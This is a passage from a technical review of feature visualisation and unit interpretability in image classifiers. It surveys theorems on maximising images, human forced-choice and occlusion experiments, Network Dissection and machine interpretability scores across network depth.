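Knowing which inputs minimise and maximise a unit's activation often doesn't reveal how it responds to other inputs, as two simple functions show. On the interval from 0 to 1, both x¹⁰ and x⁰·¹ have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1. Yet at x = 0.5 the first is about 0.001 and the second about 0.93. Someone who knows only the extremes must make the same prediction for both functions, so their prediction at x = 0.5 will be wrong by at least 0.46 for one of them.

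The proof uses a more extreme pair of functions, made of straight lines. One stays at its minimum until halfway between x_min and x_max, then climbs to its maximum. The other starts climbing at once and reaches its maximum by the halfway point. The two differ by the full range at that point, so any single prediction must be off by at least half the range for one of them, which is no better than always guessing the middle. The prediction must also put one of them on the wrong side of the middle.

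The same ambiguity arises for the mixed unit u = 0.8a + 0.6b, where a and b are the shares of an image that cats and cars fill. This unit and one that ignores cars, u = 0.8a, both have an all-cat maximising image, a maximum of 0.8 and a minimum of 0. They differ on an image full of cars, where the mixed unit gives 0.6 and the other gives 0.

Knowing more about the function could narrow the possibilities, so Geirhos and colleagues repeated the analysis under a range of assumptions:

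| What is known about the function | Can the extremes guarantee a good estimate of f(x)? | Can they guarantee which extreme f(x) is closer to? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a neural network trained to minimise its average error | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | No | Only if the limit is small |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
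| It only rises, or only falls, as the inputs increase | No | No |
| It is convex, meaning that it never bends downwards | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

Convexity helps slightly, since the proven lower limit on the worst error drops from half the range to a quarter. The failure of linear functions with several inputs is more surprising. Take

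f₁ = 0.9x₁ + 0.1(1 − x₂) and f₂ = 0.1x₁ + 0.9(1 − x₂).

f₁ and f₂ both have a minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and a maximum of 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) f₁ is 0.9 and f₂ is 0.1. Because each input has its own upper and lower limit, the maximum lies in a corner, and the corner shows only the sign of each weight.

This failure depends on how the search limits the inputs. If the limit is on the length of x instead, the maximising input of a linear unit points the same way as its weights, so anyone who knows that the unit is linear can recover them exactly. For example, among inputs of length 1, 3x₁ + 4x₂ is largest at (0.6, 0.8), where it equals 5, and the weights are 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that regularisation could make linear functions predictable for a similar reason. This helps little with a late unit, which depends on the pixels through dozens of nonlinear steps.

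### Guarantees and typical units

A "No" in the table means that a strict guarantee does not hold. The guarantee fails if, for almost any function, some other function of the same kind has the same extremes and the prediction is badly wrong for that other function on a single input. The inputs include every possible arrangement of pixels, nearly all of which look like static. Someone who wants to know how a unit responds to photographs could tolerate large errors on static. Geirhos and colleagues say that similar results hold for average errors, but with constants that depend on the number of inputs, which is very large for a photograph.

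The row for trained networks is also broader than its name suggests, because it includes any network that minimises its average error on some dataset. The proof uses data chosen to suit the function it needs, so it does not show that training on ImageNet produces units like the ones in the proof.

Geirhos and colleagues discuss this gap. The functions in their proofs are simple, so a network could easily learn them, but estimating how often real training produces such functions would require a much better theory of learning than anyone has. They pose this as an open problem. The theorems are also consistent with experiments in which people predict activations from maximising images better than chance. A person's guesses may happen to work for the units in the experiment, but nothing in the images guarantees that they will work for other units.

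Someone who sees a dog's snout in a maximising image assumes that the unit will respond to other snouts, respond less to half-hidden ones, and not respond to unrelated objects such as teapots. This assumption may often be right. The theorems show only that it needs evidence beyond the image itself, such as experience with similar units or tests on photographs.

Looking at more images does not remove the problem. Geirhos and colleagues note that two simple functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and still behave very differently close to those peaks, so the same problem applies to dataset examples. Zhou and colleagues add that choosing examples by a cut-off can be unstable. When strong activations are rare, many of the chosen images only just pass the cut-off, and a slightly different cut-off can select others instead. In a two-dimensional toy distribution, a small change in the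 target activation altered the set chosen this way 1.3 to 2.2 times as much as the set produced by their own method, which gives strongly activating images more weight.

If simpler functions are easier to infer from their extremes, units that behave more like linear functions should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 Inception-V1 units that an earlier study had scored for how well people could interpret them. They started gradient ascent for each unit from the 20 photographs that activated it most, and measured how much the gradient's direction changed between steps. Units whose gradient changed direction less at the start were easier for people to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36. But the relationship weakened when they included all 512 steps, and they found no relationship between interpretability and the distance of the whole path from a straight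 line. They call the evidence very preliminary.

### Advice and replies

Geirhos and colleagues recommend maximising images for exploration but not for confirmation. An image that seems to show a snout is a reason to test the unit on photographs with and without snouts, and the unit's responses to them determine whether the interpretation holds. The researchers also recommend always combining the images with other methods, including dataset examples, and running the processing test on any new visualisation method. People can alter a network so that its visualisations no longer match its behaviour, which makes the images unsuitable as the sole basis for an outside audit.

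Users of the method replied to the paper in 2023, the year it first circulated. In *Prototype Generation*, Tagade and Rumbelow (2023) present a stricter form of feature visualisation and report that its images produce natural activation paths. They measured how similar the internal activations for these images are to those for natural images, and use the result to argue against the claim that unnatural activations make the whole approach untrustworthy. If their result holds, the low scores in Inception-V1 come from a particular way of making images, and other ways can avoid them. The result doesn't affect the theorems, which apply even to a perfect search.

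Tagade and Rumbelow later changed their objective for a different reason. In their entry to a contest described in *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), they switched from maximising the logit directly to using cosine similarity, because they had found that maximising the logit tended to hide subtler features behind the stronger ones the network had learned for the class. An image can therefore follow a natural path and still leave out part of what activates its target, as the all-cat image leaves out cars.

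*Feature Accentuation* applied a version of the processing test to a method that starts from a photograph instead of noise. The test averaged Pearson correlations over all layers. Conventional maximising images again scored poorly. The accentuated photographs, which the paper calls "supernatural", scored higher than real ones. On average, they correlated more strongly with natural images of the class than those images did with each other.

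The accentuated images' high similarity scores are less remarkable than they seem, because the method penalises any move away from the original photograph's activations in a chosen layer and so builds in much of the similarity that the test measures. An image can also score higher than real photographs because it is typical of its class. Suppose each photograph's activations are a pattern common to the class plus an equal amount of independent variation. Two photographs then have a correlation of 0.5, but the common pattern on its own has a correlation of 0.71 with each of them. Geirhos and colleagues had described the similarity between photographs of a class as the most that could be expected of a good visualisation, but the accentuated images exceed it.

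A strong penalty gave excellent similarity in early layers but lower similarity in later ones. With no penalty, the images drifted towards ordinary maximising images. Intermediate penalties gave the best scores, but even then the images' activations did not always stay close to those of their starting photograph, and sometimes followed paths typical of other photographs.

Realistic images can also mislead. *Feature Accentuation* started from a photograph of an iguana and raised the "school bus" logit, one of the logits the iguana inhibited most, and the picture changed a great deal. A viewer could conclude that the network had detected something like a school bus in the iguana, when the ascent had added it. The paper proposes showing changes only in regions of the original photograph that already contributed to the logit. It also warns that realism alone does not make an image a good explanation.

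Görgün and colleagues made a related comparison in the penultimate layer of ResNet-50, using photographs and generated images of five dog breeds. On a two-dimensional map of the activations, the photographs formed five separate clusters, while images from Fourier-based maximisation gathered at a single point away from all of them. This contrasts with the late rise in Inception-V1, although such maps distort distances and the two tests used different networks and measures. Images from *VITAL* landed in the middle of the right clusters, as expected, because the method copies the activations of real photographs. Images from DeepInversion, an older method that also uses statistics of real images' activations, fell into the right clusters but not consistently in the middle, and a person could hardly recognise a dog in them.

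## Experiments with human observers

If a maximising image explains a unit, someone who studies it should be able to predict how the unit responds to photographs. The theorems of Geirhos and colleagues show that the image can't guarantee a correct prediction, but people might still be right most of the time. Several groups have measured how often they are, usually with a forced-choice task:

1. The researchers choose a unit and collect reference images, usually nine that activate it strongly and nine that activate it weakly. These are either photographs or images made by gradient ascent and descent.
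2. They add two new photographs, called queries. One activates the unit far more than the other.
3. A person looks at the references and picks the query that activates the unit more.

The person only has to notice which query has more in common with the strongly activating references, and doesn't have to name the unit's feature. Guessing gives the right answer 50 per cent of the time.

### Maximised images against photographs

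In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) applied this task to hidden units of Inception-V1, using images made with the method from *Feature Visualization*. In their first experiment, ten people familiar with convolutional networks each judged 45 units, five from each module from 3a to 5b. In each module, the researchers chose four units at random and the fifth because it looked easy to interpret.

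Participants were right 82 per cent of the time (± 4 points, two standard errors) with maximised and minimised images as references, and close to chance without any references. Maximised images therefore help people predict responses to photographs, even though Geirhos and colleagues found that such images produce unusual activations in much of the same network. Borowski and colleagues had also included photographs as a simple baseline, and with these as references participants were right 92 per cent of the time (± 2 points). They were also more confident than with maximised and minimised images, and their correct answers came about 3.7 seconds sooner.

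The comparison may favour photographs, because the queries are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation is meant to show how units behave on natural images. The maximised images also activated the units roughly ten times as much as the photographs did. The researchers tried to match the activations by stopping the ascent early, but the resulting images had little contrast and showed hardly anything recognisable.

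A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 units from every other module, varied what participants saw. When they saw a single strongly activating image, the usual presentation in many papers, their accuracy was 64 per cent with maximised images and 73 per cent with photographs. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating references, it was 72 per cent for maximised images and 91 per cent for photographs. The ten experts among the participants did no better than the others.

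The 72 per cent is ten percentage points lower than the result for the same kind of display in the first experiment. The scores are hard to compare, though, because the units and most of the conditions had changed.

In the first experiment, accuracy showed no clear trend with depth. Only the first module, 3a, and the last, 5b, seemed slightly harder than the rest, with both kinds of reference. This effect is much smaller than the collages for 5b in *Feature Visualization* would suggest. The task may explain some of the difference, because observers could use feathers in a collage to choose a bird over a lorry even if they couldn't say what the unit represents.

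The experiment could also have missed a real decline. Ten people each judged five units per module, which gives 50 answers per module for each kind of reference. If the true accuracy is 82 per cent, the 95 per cent interval from sampling error is about 11 points either way, and wider if answers about the same unit tend to agree. Five units are also a small sample of the 1,024 in module 5b.

Some late units were very easy and others very hard. All ten participants were right about channel 720 in module 5a with both kinds of reference. For channel 844 in 5b, nine were right with maximised images but only four with photographs. For channel 451 in 4d, four were right with maximised images and nine with photographs. Borowski and colleagues suspect that, for these last two channels, the less helpful references were too varied for people to find what they had in common. Although photographs helped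 more on average, maximised images may therefore be the better guide to some late units.

### Covering part of an image

Maximised images are meant to isolate what causes a unit's response. In photographs, for example, dog eyes nearly always appear with the rest of a dog's face. A maximised image might show that only the eyes cause the response, and a person who knows this should be able to predict how the response changes when something covers the eyes.

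Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether feature visualisations help people understand what causes a unit to activate. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered part of it with a square patch of 90 × 90 pixels, about 16 per cent of the image. They searched all positions for the one where the patch reduced the activation most and the one where it reduced it least. Participants saw both versions and chose the one they thought activated the unit more.

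The experiment covered 18 units of Inception-V1, two from each module. Each participant saw only one kind of reference, and all the references were strongly activating. There were 50 online participants for each kind:

| References | Accuracy of online participants |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine maximised images | 67% |
| Nine photographs, five photographs with four maximised images, or nine photographs blurred outside the most important patch | 66–67% |

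The abstract gives 68 per cent for maximised images instead of 67, but the conclusion is the same. All the references helped a little, but maximised images helped no more than the alternatives, and showing both kinds together brought no extra benefit.

People could do fairly well without knowing anything about the unit. Choosing the version in which the patch covered less of the main object was correct 63 per cent of the time, and so was choosing the version whose patch hid the less varied pixels. Two of the researchers did the whole task and were only 1 to 6 percentage points more accurate than the online participants, so lack of effort doesn't explain the low scores.

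The result counts against the claim that maximised images give people special insight into what causes a unit to activate, at least for these units. But a square patch of fixed size is a crude intervention. It can hide an eye together with half of the face, and then knowing that only the eye matters doesn't help. Participants did better when the two versions differed more in activation, which suggests that some trials were hard because the patch made little difference wherever it was placed.

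Late units did not appear to be especially difficult. One of the easiest units was in module 5a, and its references and queries seemed to share a pattern of yellow and black. People were clearly below chance on only one unit, which was in 3b, the second module. However, two units per module are too few to show a trend.

### Nine networks

Networks newer than Inception-V1 might have units that are easier to understand. Larger networks also have more units to divide their features among, which could reduce superposition. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, reused the forced-choice task with two queries from opposite ends of a unit's range to test nine networks. These ranged in size from Inception-V1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. The others included ResNet-50, a version of ResNet-50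 trained to resist adversarial examples, a vision transformer, and two CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions and were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million.

The study collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed the checks for attention and effort. Thirty people judged each unit. With photographs as references, accuracy was around 80 per cent for every network, and few of the differences between networks were statistically significant. No network was easier to interpret than Inception-V1, and neither more weights nor more training images improved interpretability.

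Photographs were again more helpful than maximised images for every network that the researchers tested with both. They left out the two transformers because they knew of no sound way to make maximised images for them. For the other seven networks, they adjusted the gradient ascent for each unit, since settings tuned for Inception-V1 worked badly elsewhere. They made the images as different from one another as possible while ensuring that each activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph. Resistance to adversarial examples made ResNet-50's maximised images more useful, but still less useful than photographs.

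Zimmermann and colleagues also tested whether a layer's position correlated with people's average accuracy on its units when photographs served as references. Most networks showed no substantial correlation, but in both CLIP models it was strong, and people found the later layers easier. The researchers suggest that training on very large datasets may make later layers more interpretable and earlier ones less so.

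This is the broadest evidence on depth from human observers, and it contradicts the idea that units generally become harder to understand towards the end of a network. But it is coarse, because the researchers sampled 84 units per network, each time picking a random layer and then a unit within it. ResNet-50 has more than a hundred layers of the kinds they sampled, so most of the layers in its analysis probably contribute a single unit. The published analysis by depth also covers only photographs, so maximised images could still become less useful in later layers even if photographs do not.

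All these scores come from an easy version of the task, in which the queries were among the ImageNet photographs that activated the unit most and least strongly. For ResNet-50 and its CLIP counterpart, the researchers repeated the experiment with the same references but less extreme queries. Accuracy fell sharply when the stronger query came from the 99th percentile, even though it still activated the unit more strongly than 99 per cent of photographs did. With maximised images as references, accuracy fell almost to chance.

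People who can recognise the images that activate a unit most strongly therefore know little about its response to more ordinary ones. The theorems of Geirhos and colleagues allow for this kind of failure. One possible reason is that the unit is mixed, so its reference images may show only cats while a query image from the 99th percentile of its activations shows a car.

Zimmermann and colleagues think such a change of subject is unlikely to make the harder task unfair, because the activations of the units they examined had a single peak and tapered off smoothly. However, a smooth distribution can contain more than one feature. If activations for cats range from 3 to 6 and those for cars from 2 to 5, the two ranges overlap and may not produce separate peaks.

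The responses are public, and Zimmermann and others later automated the task by replacing the person with a measure of visual similarity.

### Correct answers by elimination

In the forced-choice task, a person can be right without understanding what activates the unit. If the weakly activating references all show corn and one of the queries does too, the person can choose the other query by elimination. A few participants told Borowski and colleagues in interviews that they reasoned this way.

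Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this matters for two of the nine networks from 2023. They kept the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, ranked around 25,000th out of 50,000. These photographs give almost no information about what activates the unit strongly, so a person who relied on them would perform at chance. Participants were correct in 60.0 per cent of 2,480 trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent of 1,840 trials for the vision transformer ViT-B/32. Both results are significantly above 50 per cent, and their confidence intervals do not overlap.

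The 2023 study reported 83 per cent for ResNet-50 and 80 per cent for the transformer. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 percentage points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for the transformer, which reverses their ranking.

The reversal depends on subtraction being the right correction, which is doubtful. A network with a baseline of 60 per cent can gain at most 40 points, while one with a baseline of 53.6 can gain 46.4. A common alternative assumes that people understand the unit in a share k of trials and otherwise succeed at the baseline rate b, so that

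accuracy = k + (1 − k)b, and k = (accuracy − b) / (1 − b).

For ResNet-50 this gives k = 0.23/0.40 ≈ 0.58, and for the transformer 0.264/0.464 ≈ 0.57, so the two are practically equal by this measure. The control experiment therefore shows that a small difference in raw accuracy means little, but it does not show that the transformer is easier to understand.

The same problem could distort comparisons between layers, because nobody has measured a separate baseline for each layer. Suppose accuracy is 82 per cent in both an early and a late layer, but elimination alone gives 52 per cent in the early one and 62 per cent in the late one. Then k falls from 0.63 in the early layer to 0.53 in the late one, even though raw accuracy is the same. This could easily happen if weakly activating photographs in late layers tend to show one kind of object, which is easier to rule out than a texture. If elimination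 is easier in early layers, equal raw accuracy would instead hide a rise in k.

The 2021 occlusion experiment largely avoids this problem. It used no weakly activating references, and both queries were versions of the same photograph, so participants could not rule one out by its subject. It also directly measured how well people do without references.

### Pointing at features and naming them

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with tasks that participants could not solve by ruling out an alternative. They studied six vision transformers. Two of them, ViT-S and ViT-B, were trained on labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models, general-purpose models that other systems build on. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images without labels, and CLIP and SigLIP on images paired with text. All but ViT-S were similar in size.

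The researchers examined only each model's last representation, which for the two supervised models is the output of the penultimate layer. They tested features found by a sparse autoencoder, each a direction in that representation, rather than individual units. To compare similar features across models, they used the same 559 photographs for all six and took the three features that contributed most to a class prediction for each photograph. This produced between 545 and 1,305 different features per model.

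For every feature, participants saw an image made with MACO, the method of Fel and colleagues that fixes the strength of each wave. They also saw nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, each with a heatmap showing where the feature responded. They then did one of two tasks. In the pointing task, they clicked on a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond. In the naming task, they described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed the checks.

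The pointing score compares the heatmap's value at the click with its values elsewhere. Let p be the share of pixels with a value no higher than the one clicked, and p_μ the same share for the heatmap's average value. The score is

s = 0.5 p/p_μ if p < p_μ, and s = 0.5 + 0.5(p − p_μ)/(1 − p_μ) otherwise.

If the average value lies at the 70th percentile, for example, a click at the 85th scores 0.75. A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5. Colin and colleagues describe this score as chance, but a click at a random position has an expected score of 0.75 − 0.5p_μ, which is 0.4 in this example. The expected score from guessing therefore still varies between features. It is lower when the response is concentrated in a small region, because most pixels then lie below the average.

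The naming task had two measures, plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the similarity, measured by CLIP, between a description and small crops of the nine photographs around where the feature responded most. This similarity averages 0.19 for unrelated descriptions and crops. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
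|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing (out of 100) | 80.3 | 86 | 71 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

ViT-B scored higher than every foundation model of its size on all three measures of understanding. People could usually tell where its features would respond, so people can understand features in a penultimate layer, at least if an autoencoder has extracted them and they matter to the classification.

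The size of ViT-B's lead is less certain, because the heatmaps are estimates. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a different method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP. Colin and colleagues also do not report how accurately people click without seeing any explanation. In the occlusion experiment, attending to the main object was enough to beat chance, and clicking on the main object might be enough here.

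Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They were most confident about DINOv2, although its features ranked last on pointing and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Overall, confidence correlated only weakly with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30). The forced-choice data from 2023 showed a similar problem with maximised images. Confident answers were more often right for two networks at most, compared with almost all the networks when the references were photographs. Finding a maximised image convincing is therefore not evidence of having interpreted it correctly.

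Understanding did correlate with how concentrated a feature's response was. Across the six models, the average concentration of the heatmaps had a correlation of 0.91 with the pointing score and 0.99 with plausibility. An obvious interpretation is that people can see what to look at when the response covers a small region, but have to guess what matters when it is spread over the whole scene. This could be relevant to late layers in general, because their receptive fields can cover the whole image.

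This evidence is limited, however, because it comes from only six models, and models that differ in concentration also differ in many other ways. The 2023 study found no similar relationship among the individual units of convolutional networks. Neither the local contrast of a unit's activations nor how rarely the unit responded predicted how well people understood it. Both results could be correct, since one compares whole models and the other compares units within a model.

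Accuracy on ImageNet did not significantly predict any of the scores. The correlations were negative, between −0.48 and −0.60, but with six models only a very strong correlation would have been significant. The result agrees with the finding from 2023 that better classifiers are not easier to interpret.

### Comparing early and late layers

The 2026 study cannot show whether late layers are harder to understand, because it has no early layer for comparison. Its participants also saw the maximised image, the photographs and the heatmaps together, so their scores don't isolate the maximised image's contribution. That contribution may have been small, since in the occlusion experiment a mixture of photographs and maximised images helped no more than photographs alone.

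Late units may mix features that the autoencoder separates. If so, the separated features could score highly even if nobody could interpret the units themselves. Colin and others compared units with such feature directions in a human experiment in 2024, but there are no unit scores for the six models from 2026.

The forced-choice experiments test units at several depths, but they measure something narrower than whether a person knows what a unit represents. If a unit responds to both cats and cars but the reference images show only cats, a participant can correctly choose a cat over a teapot without learning that the unit also responds to cars. If the stronger query is a car, the same participant may well fail. A unit with several unrelated features can therefore get a high or a low score, depending on whether the references and the query show the same feature.

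This may be why accuracy in module 5b was only slightly lower than elsewhere, even though its images look like collages to people who try to name what they show. A naming task could detect such mixtures, because people who noticed different parts would give different descriptions. Colin and colleagues used their naming task only on features from the last representation. A much more direct test of whether late units are harder to interpret would use the task on units from early, middle and late layers of one network, and show maximised images and photographs to separate groups.

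## Automated scores of units from early to late layers

In 2013, Szegedy and others questioned whether single units deserve special attention. They compared the photographs that most activated a unit in a network's last feature layer with those that most activated a random direction, meaning a combination of the layer's units with random weights. The photographs for random directions seemed to share themes just as clearly as those for units. Szegedy and others concluded that the layer's meaning lies in its activation space as a whole rather than in its separate units.

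They judged the themes by eye, and *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014) objects that people are very good at finding a theme in random objects. In one experiment, people found themes such as motel service in random lists of words. The objection also applies to anyone who calls a unit meaningful after looking at its top images. Automated scores avoid it by applying one fixed rule to every unit. They can also cover whole layers, whereas the experiments with human observers tested only a few units per layer.

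### Overlap with labelled concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, treat each unit as if its job were to outline some concept in photographs. They compare it with Broden, a collection of images that combines several sets of labels for objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours. Most of the labels mark individual pixels. The method has four steps:

1. Run the network on every image and record the unit's activation at every position.
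2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions across the collection.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labels and mark the region M where it exceeds the threshold.
4. For each concept, compare M with the labelled region L. Divide their overlap by the area that either one covers, with both summed over the images:

IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|.

A unit counts as a detector of a concept if this ratio, the intersection over union, is above 0.04. If a unit passes for several concepts, only the best match counts. A layer's score is the number of different concepts its units detect.

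The threshold of 0.04 is lenient enough to pass units that respond to several unrelated objects. Suppose dogs fill 2 per cent of the pixels and a unit's active region covers 0.5 per cent. If that region lies entirely on dogs, the ratio of overlap to union is 0.25. If it is divided equally among dogs, cars and two other unrelated objects, each of which also fills 2 per cent of the pixels, the overlap with dogs is 0.125 per cent of the pixels and the union is 2.375 per cent, so the ratio is 0.053. The second unit still passes as a detector of one object, although three quarters of its strongest responses are to other things. Network Dissection therefore can't distinguish a polysemantic unit from a unit with one meaning.

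The same arithmetic excludes some concepts. If a unit is active on 0.5 per cent of the pixels, it can't reach 0.04 for a concept that fills more than 12.5 per cent of them or less than 0.02 per cent. The 11 colours fill about 9 per cent each on average, so the most common ones may well be too large to match. Rare objects can be too small, and Broden includes concepts with as few as ten images. These limits may partly explain why only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit, a criticism made in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023). The paper also notes that only a small fraction of units pass the threshold, even in the ResNet that scored best.

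Bau and colleagues applied the method to every convolutional layer of two AlexNets, one trained on ImageNet and one on Places205, a set of photographs in 205 categories of scene. Colours and textures dominated the first two layers, and more detectors of objects and parts appeared in the fifth and last. For the scene network they also asked people to check the labels. Each person saw 15 images with the unit's most active regions highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of them. Some phrases came from people who had described the units in earlier research, and others from Network Dissection:

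| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units whose human description the raters accepted | 57 of 96 (59%) | 126 of 256 (49%) | 247 of 384 (64%) | 258 of 384 (67%) | 194 of 256 (76%) |
| Of these, human descriptions that a second group accepted | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Of these, Network Dissection labels that raters accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

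After the second layer, people could describe a growing share of the units. Part of the rise in the bottom row comes from Broden's labels, which cover 584 objects and 234 parts but only 47 textures and 11 colours. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that the colour and texture labels fit only a minority of the first-layer units that people could describe. The top row doesn't depend on Broden's labels, so its rise is better evidence. It may still be biased towards objects, because people agree more readily on "lamp" than on a name for a texture.

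However, conv5 doesn't count as a late layer here, because AlexNet has two fully connected hidden layers after it. Network Dissection can't score those layers because their units have no spatial positions to compare with a label. Nguyen and colleagues found blends in those same layers, such as a yellow dog combined with a bathtub.

### Rotating the axes

Bau and colleagues also used Network Dissection to repeat the comparison between units and random directions without judging by eye. They randomly rotated the activations of the 256 units in the fifth layer of the scene network, so that each new axis mixed all the units. The rest of the network can undo the rotation, so it classifies every image as before.

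The rotated axes matched 80 per cent fewer concepts than the original units. The smaller the rotation in the same direction, the fewer concepts it removed. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the work, reports a significant drop in both networks it tested. For most of the concepts it illustrates, the best single unit was also a better match than the best rotated axis.

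This contradicts the claim that units are no more meaningful than random directions, at least in that layer. The class scores alone don't favour any set of axes, so something in the earlier layers or in training, most plausibly the ReLU, seems to align some features with units.

The result has two limits. A fifth of the matches remained after the rotation, so some random directions do follow a concept, which may be what Szegedy and others had noticed. The test also compares units only with random directions, so well-chosen directions could still be better than units. In the invented layer with cats and cars, unit 1 mixes the two and unit 1 minus unit 2 separates them, but a random rotation is unlikely to produce exactly that difference.

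Overlap also doesn't show what a unit does for the classifier, an objection raised in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) partly answers this by manipulating units as well as observing them, and relates the concepts to the scene classes they matter for.

### A machine in place of the observer

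Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the forced-choice task. A program compares the two queries with the strongly and weakly activating references and estimates the chance of choosing the right query. It uses DreamSim, a measure of visual similarity whose developers tuned it to human judgements. For a query q, let

Δ(q) = (average similarity to the strong references) − (average similarity to the weak references).

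If q⁺ is the query that activates the unit more and q⁻ the other, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

p = σ([Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)] / α), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 such tasks. The researchers set the constant α to 0.16 by fitting it to 5 per cent of the units that people had judged. Their printed formula multiplies by α, but then p could never exceed 0.66, and they report scores of 0.99, so their program presumably divides by α.

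For example, suppose q⁺ has an average similarity of 0.50 to the strong references and 0.30 to the weak ones, and q⁻ has 0.35 and 0.40. Then Δ(q⁺) = 0.20, Δ(q⁻) = −0.05, and p = σ(0.25/0.16) ≈ 0.83.

Across the 767 units from the 2023 study of nine networks, the score had a correlation of 0.80 with people's accuracy. About 30 people had judged each unit, and chance variation in their answers would limit even a perfect predictor to about 0.82. With two older similarity measures, the correlation was only 0.70 and about 0.5. Zimmermann and colleagues also tested the score's predictions on new units. In each of Inception-V1 and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and gave them to 236 new participants. The high-scoring units were easier than randomly chosen units, and the low-scoring units were harder.

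A score that predicts people's accuracy well may still be a poor measure of understanding, because the program, like a person, can succeed by ruling out a query that resembles the weak references. The published correlation also pools units from all depths, so the score might be less accurate in some layers than in others.

### The depth curve

Because the score needs no participants, Zimmermann and colleagues could apply it to more than 70 million units in 835 networks, all trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. They estimate that the same experiment with people would cost over a billion dollars. Network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and Inception-V1 had the highest.

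The analysis excludes each network's first and last layers and gives the rest positions from 0 to 1 in order of depth. The average score starts high, falls over the first fifth of the network, then rises steadily until the last tenth, where it falls again. Convolutional and linear layers follow this pattern, as do two of the three kinds of normalisation layer, which rescale activations. Scores for the third kind, group normalisation, show no correlation with depth.

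Over most of the network, the strongest dataset examples are easier to match in later layers, so these scores do not show a steady decline in interpretability. But averaging makes the trend look stronger than it is. For convolutional and linear layers, the correlation between depth and score is 0.85 when the layers are sorted by depth into 30 groups and each group's scores are averaged. Without the grouping it is 0.38, so a straight-line trend accounts for only about 14 per cent of the variation between layers.

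The final drop covers only a few layers. In ResNet-50, the last tenth is about five convolutions, which make up the last block and most of the one before. In Inception-V1, where each module contains six convolutions, it is roughly module 5b. A curve averaged over hundreds of networks may not describe either network. Still, the drop occurs around the layers where *Feature Visualization* described collages and where Borowski and colleagues found people slightly less accurate. The omitted last layer is normally the one that computes the logits, so the drop is in hidden layers.

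An average score can fall because all units become slightly harder to interpret or because a few become unreadable. In the networks with the widest spread of scores, Zimmermann and colleagues found a separate group of units just above 0.5, the score expected from guessing. They didn't publish the distribution of scores for the last tenth of layers.

### Width, accuracy and training

Depth may not cause the long rise. Later layers are often wider, and wider layers scored higher, as one would expect if more units mean less sharing. In convolutional and linear layers, the correlation between relative width and score was 0.94 for averages of five groups and 0.26 for individual layers. In batch normalisation layers, it was only 0.06 for individual layers. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that other factors, including depth, may explain the link with width. Nobody has yet separated the effects of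 depth and width across these networks.

More accurate networks tended to have lower average scores, with a correlation between −0.5 and −0.6. This result, from a larger sample, is more pessimistic than that of the earlier study of nine networks, which found only that better classifiers were not easier to interpret.

The researchers saw a similar trade-off within a single network. They trained a ResNet-50 for 100 epochs, or passes through the training images, and scored it after each one. The average score rose to about 0.93 after the first epoch, mainly because later layers improved, and then declined for the rest of training. The last convolutional layer was among those whose scores fell most after the first epoch. The researchers suspect that the network first learns simple detectors, for colours or plain shapes, and then replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to recognise.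 If this is right, distance from the pixels isn't the only reason late units are hard to read, since they were easier to read when the network was a worse classifier.

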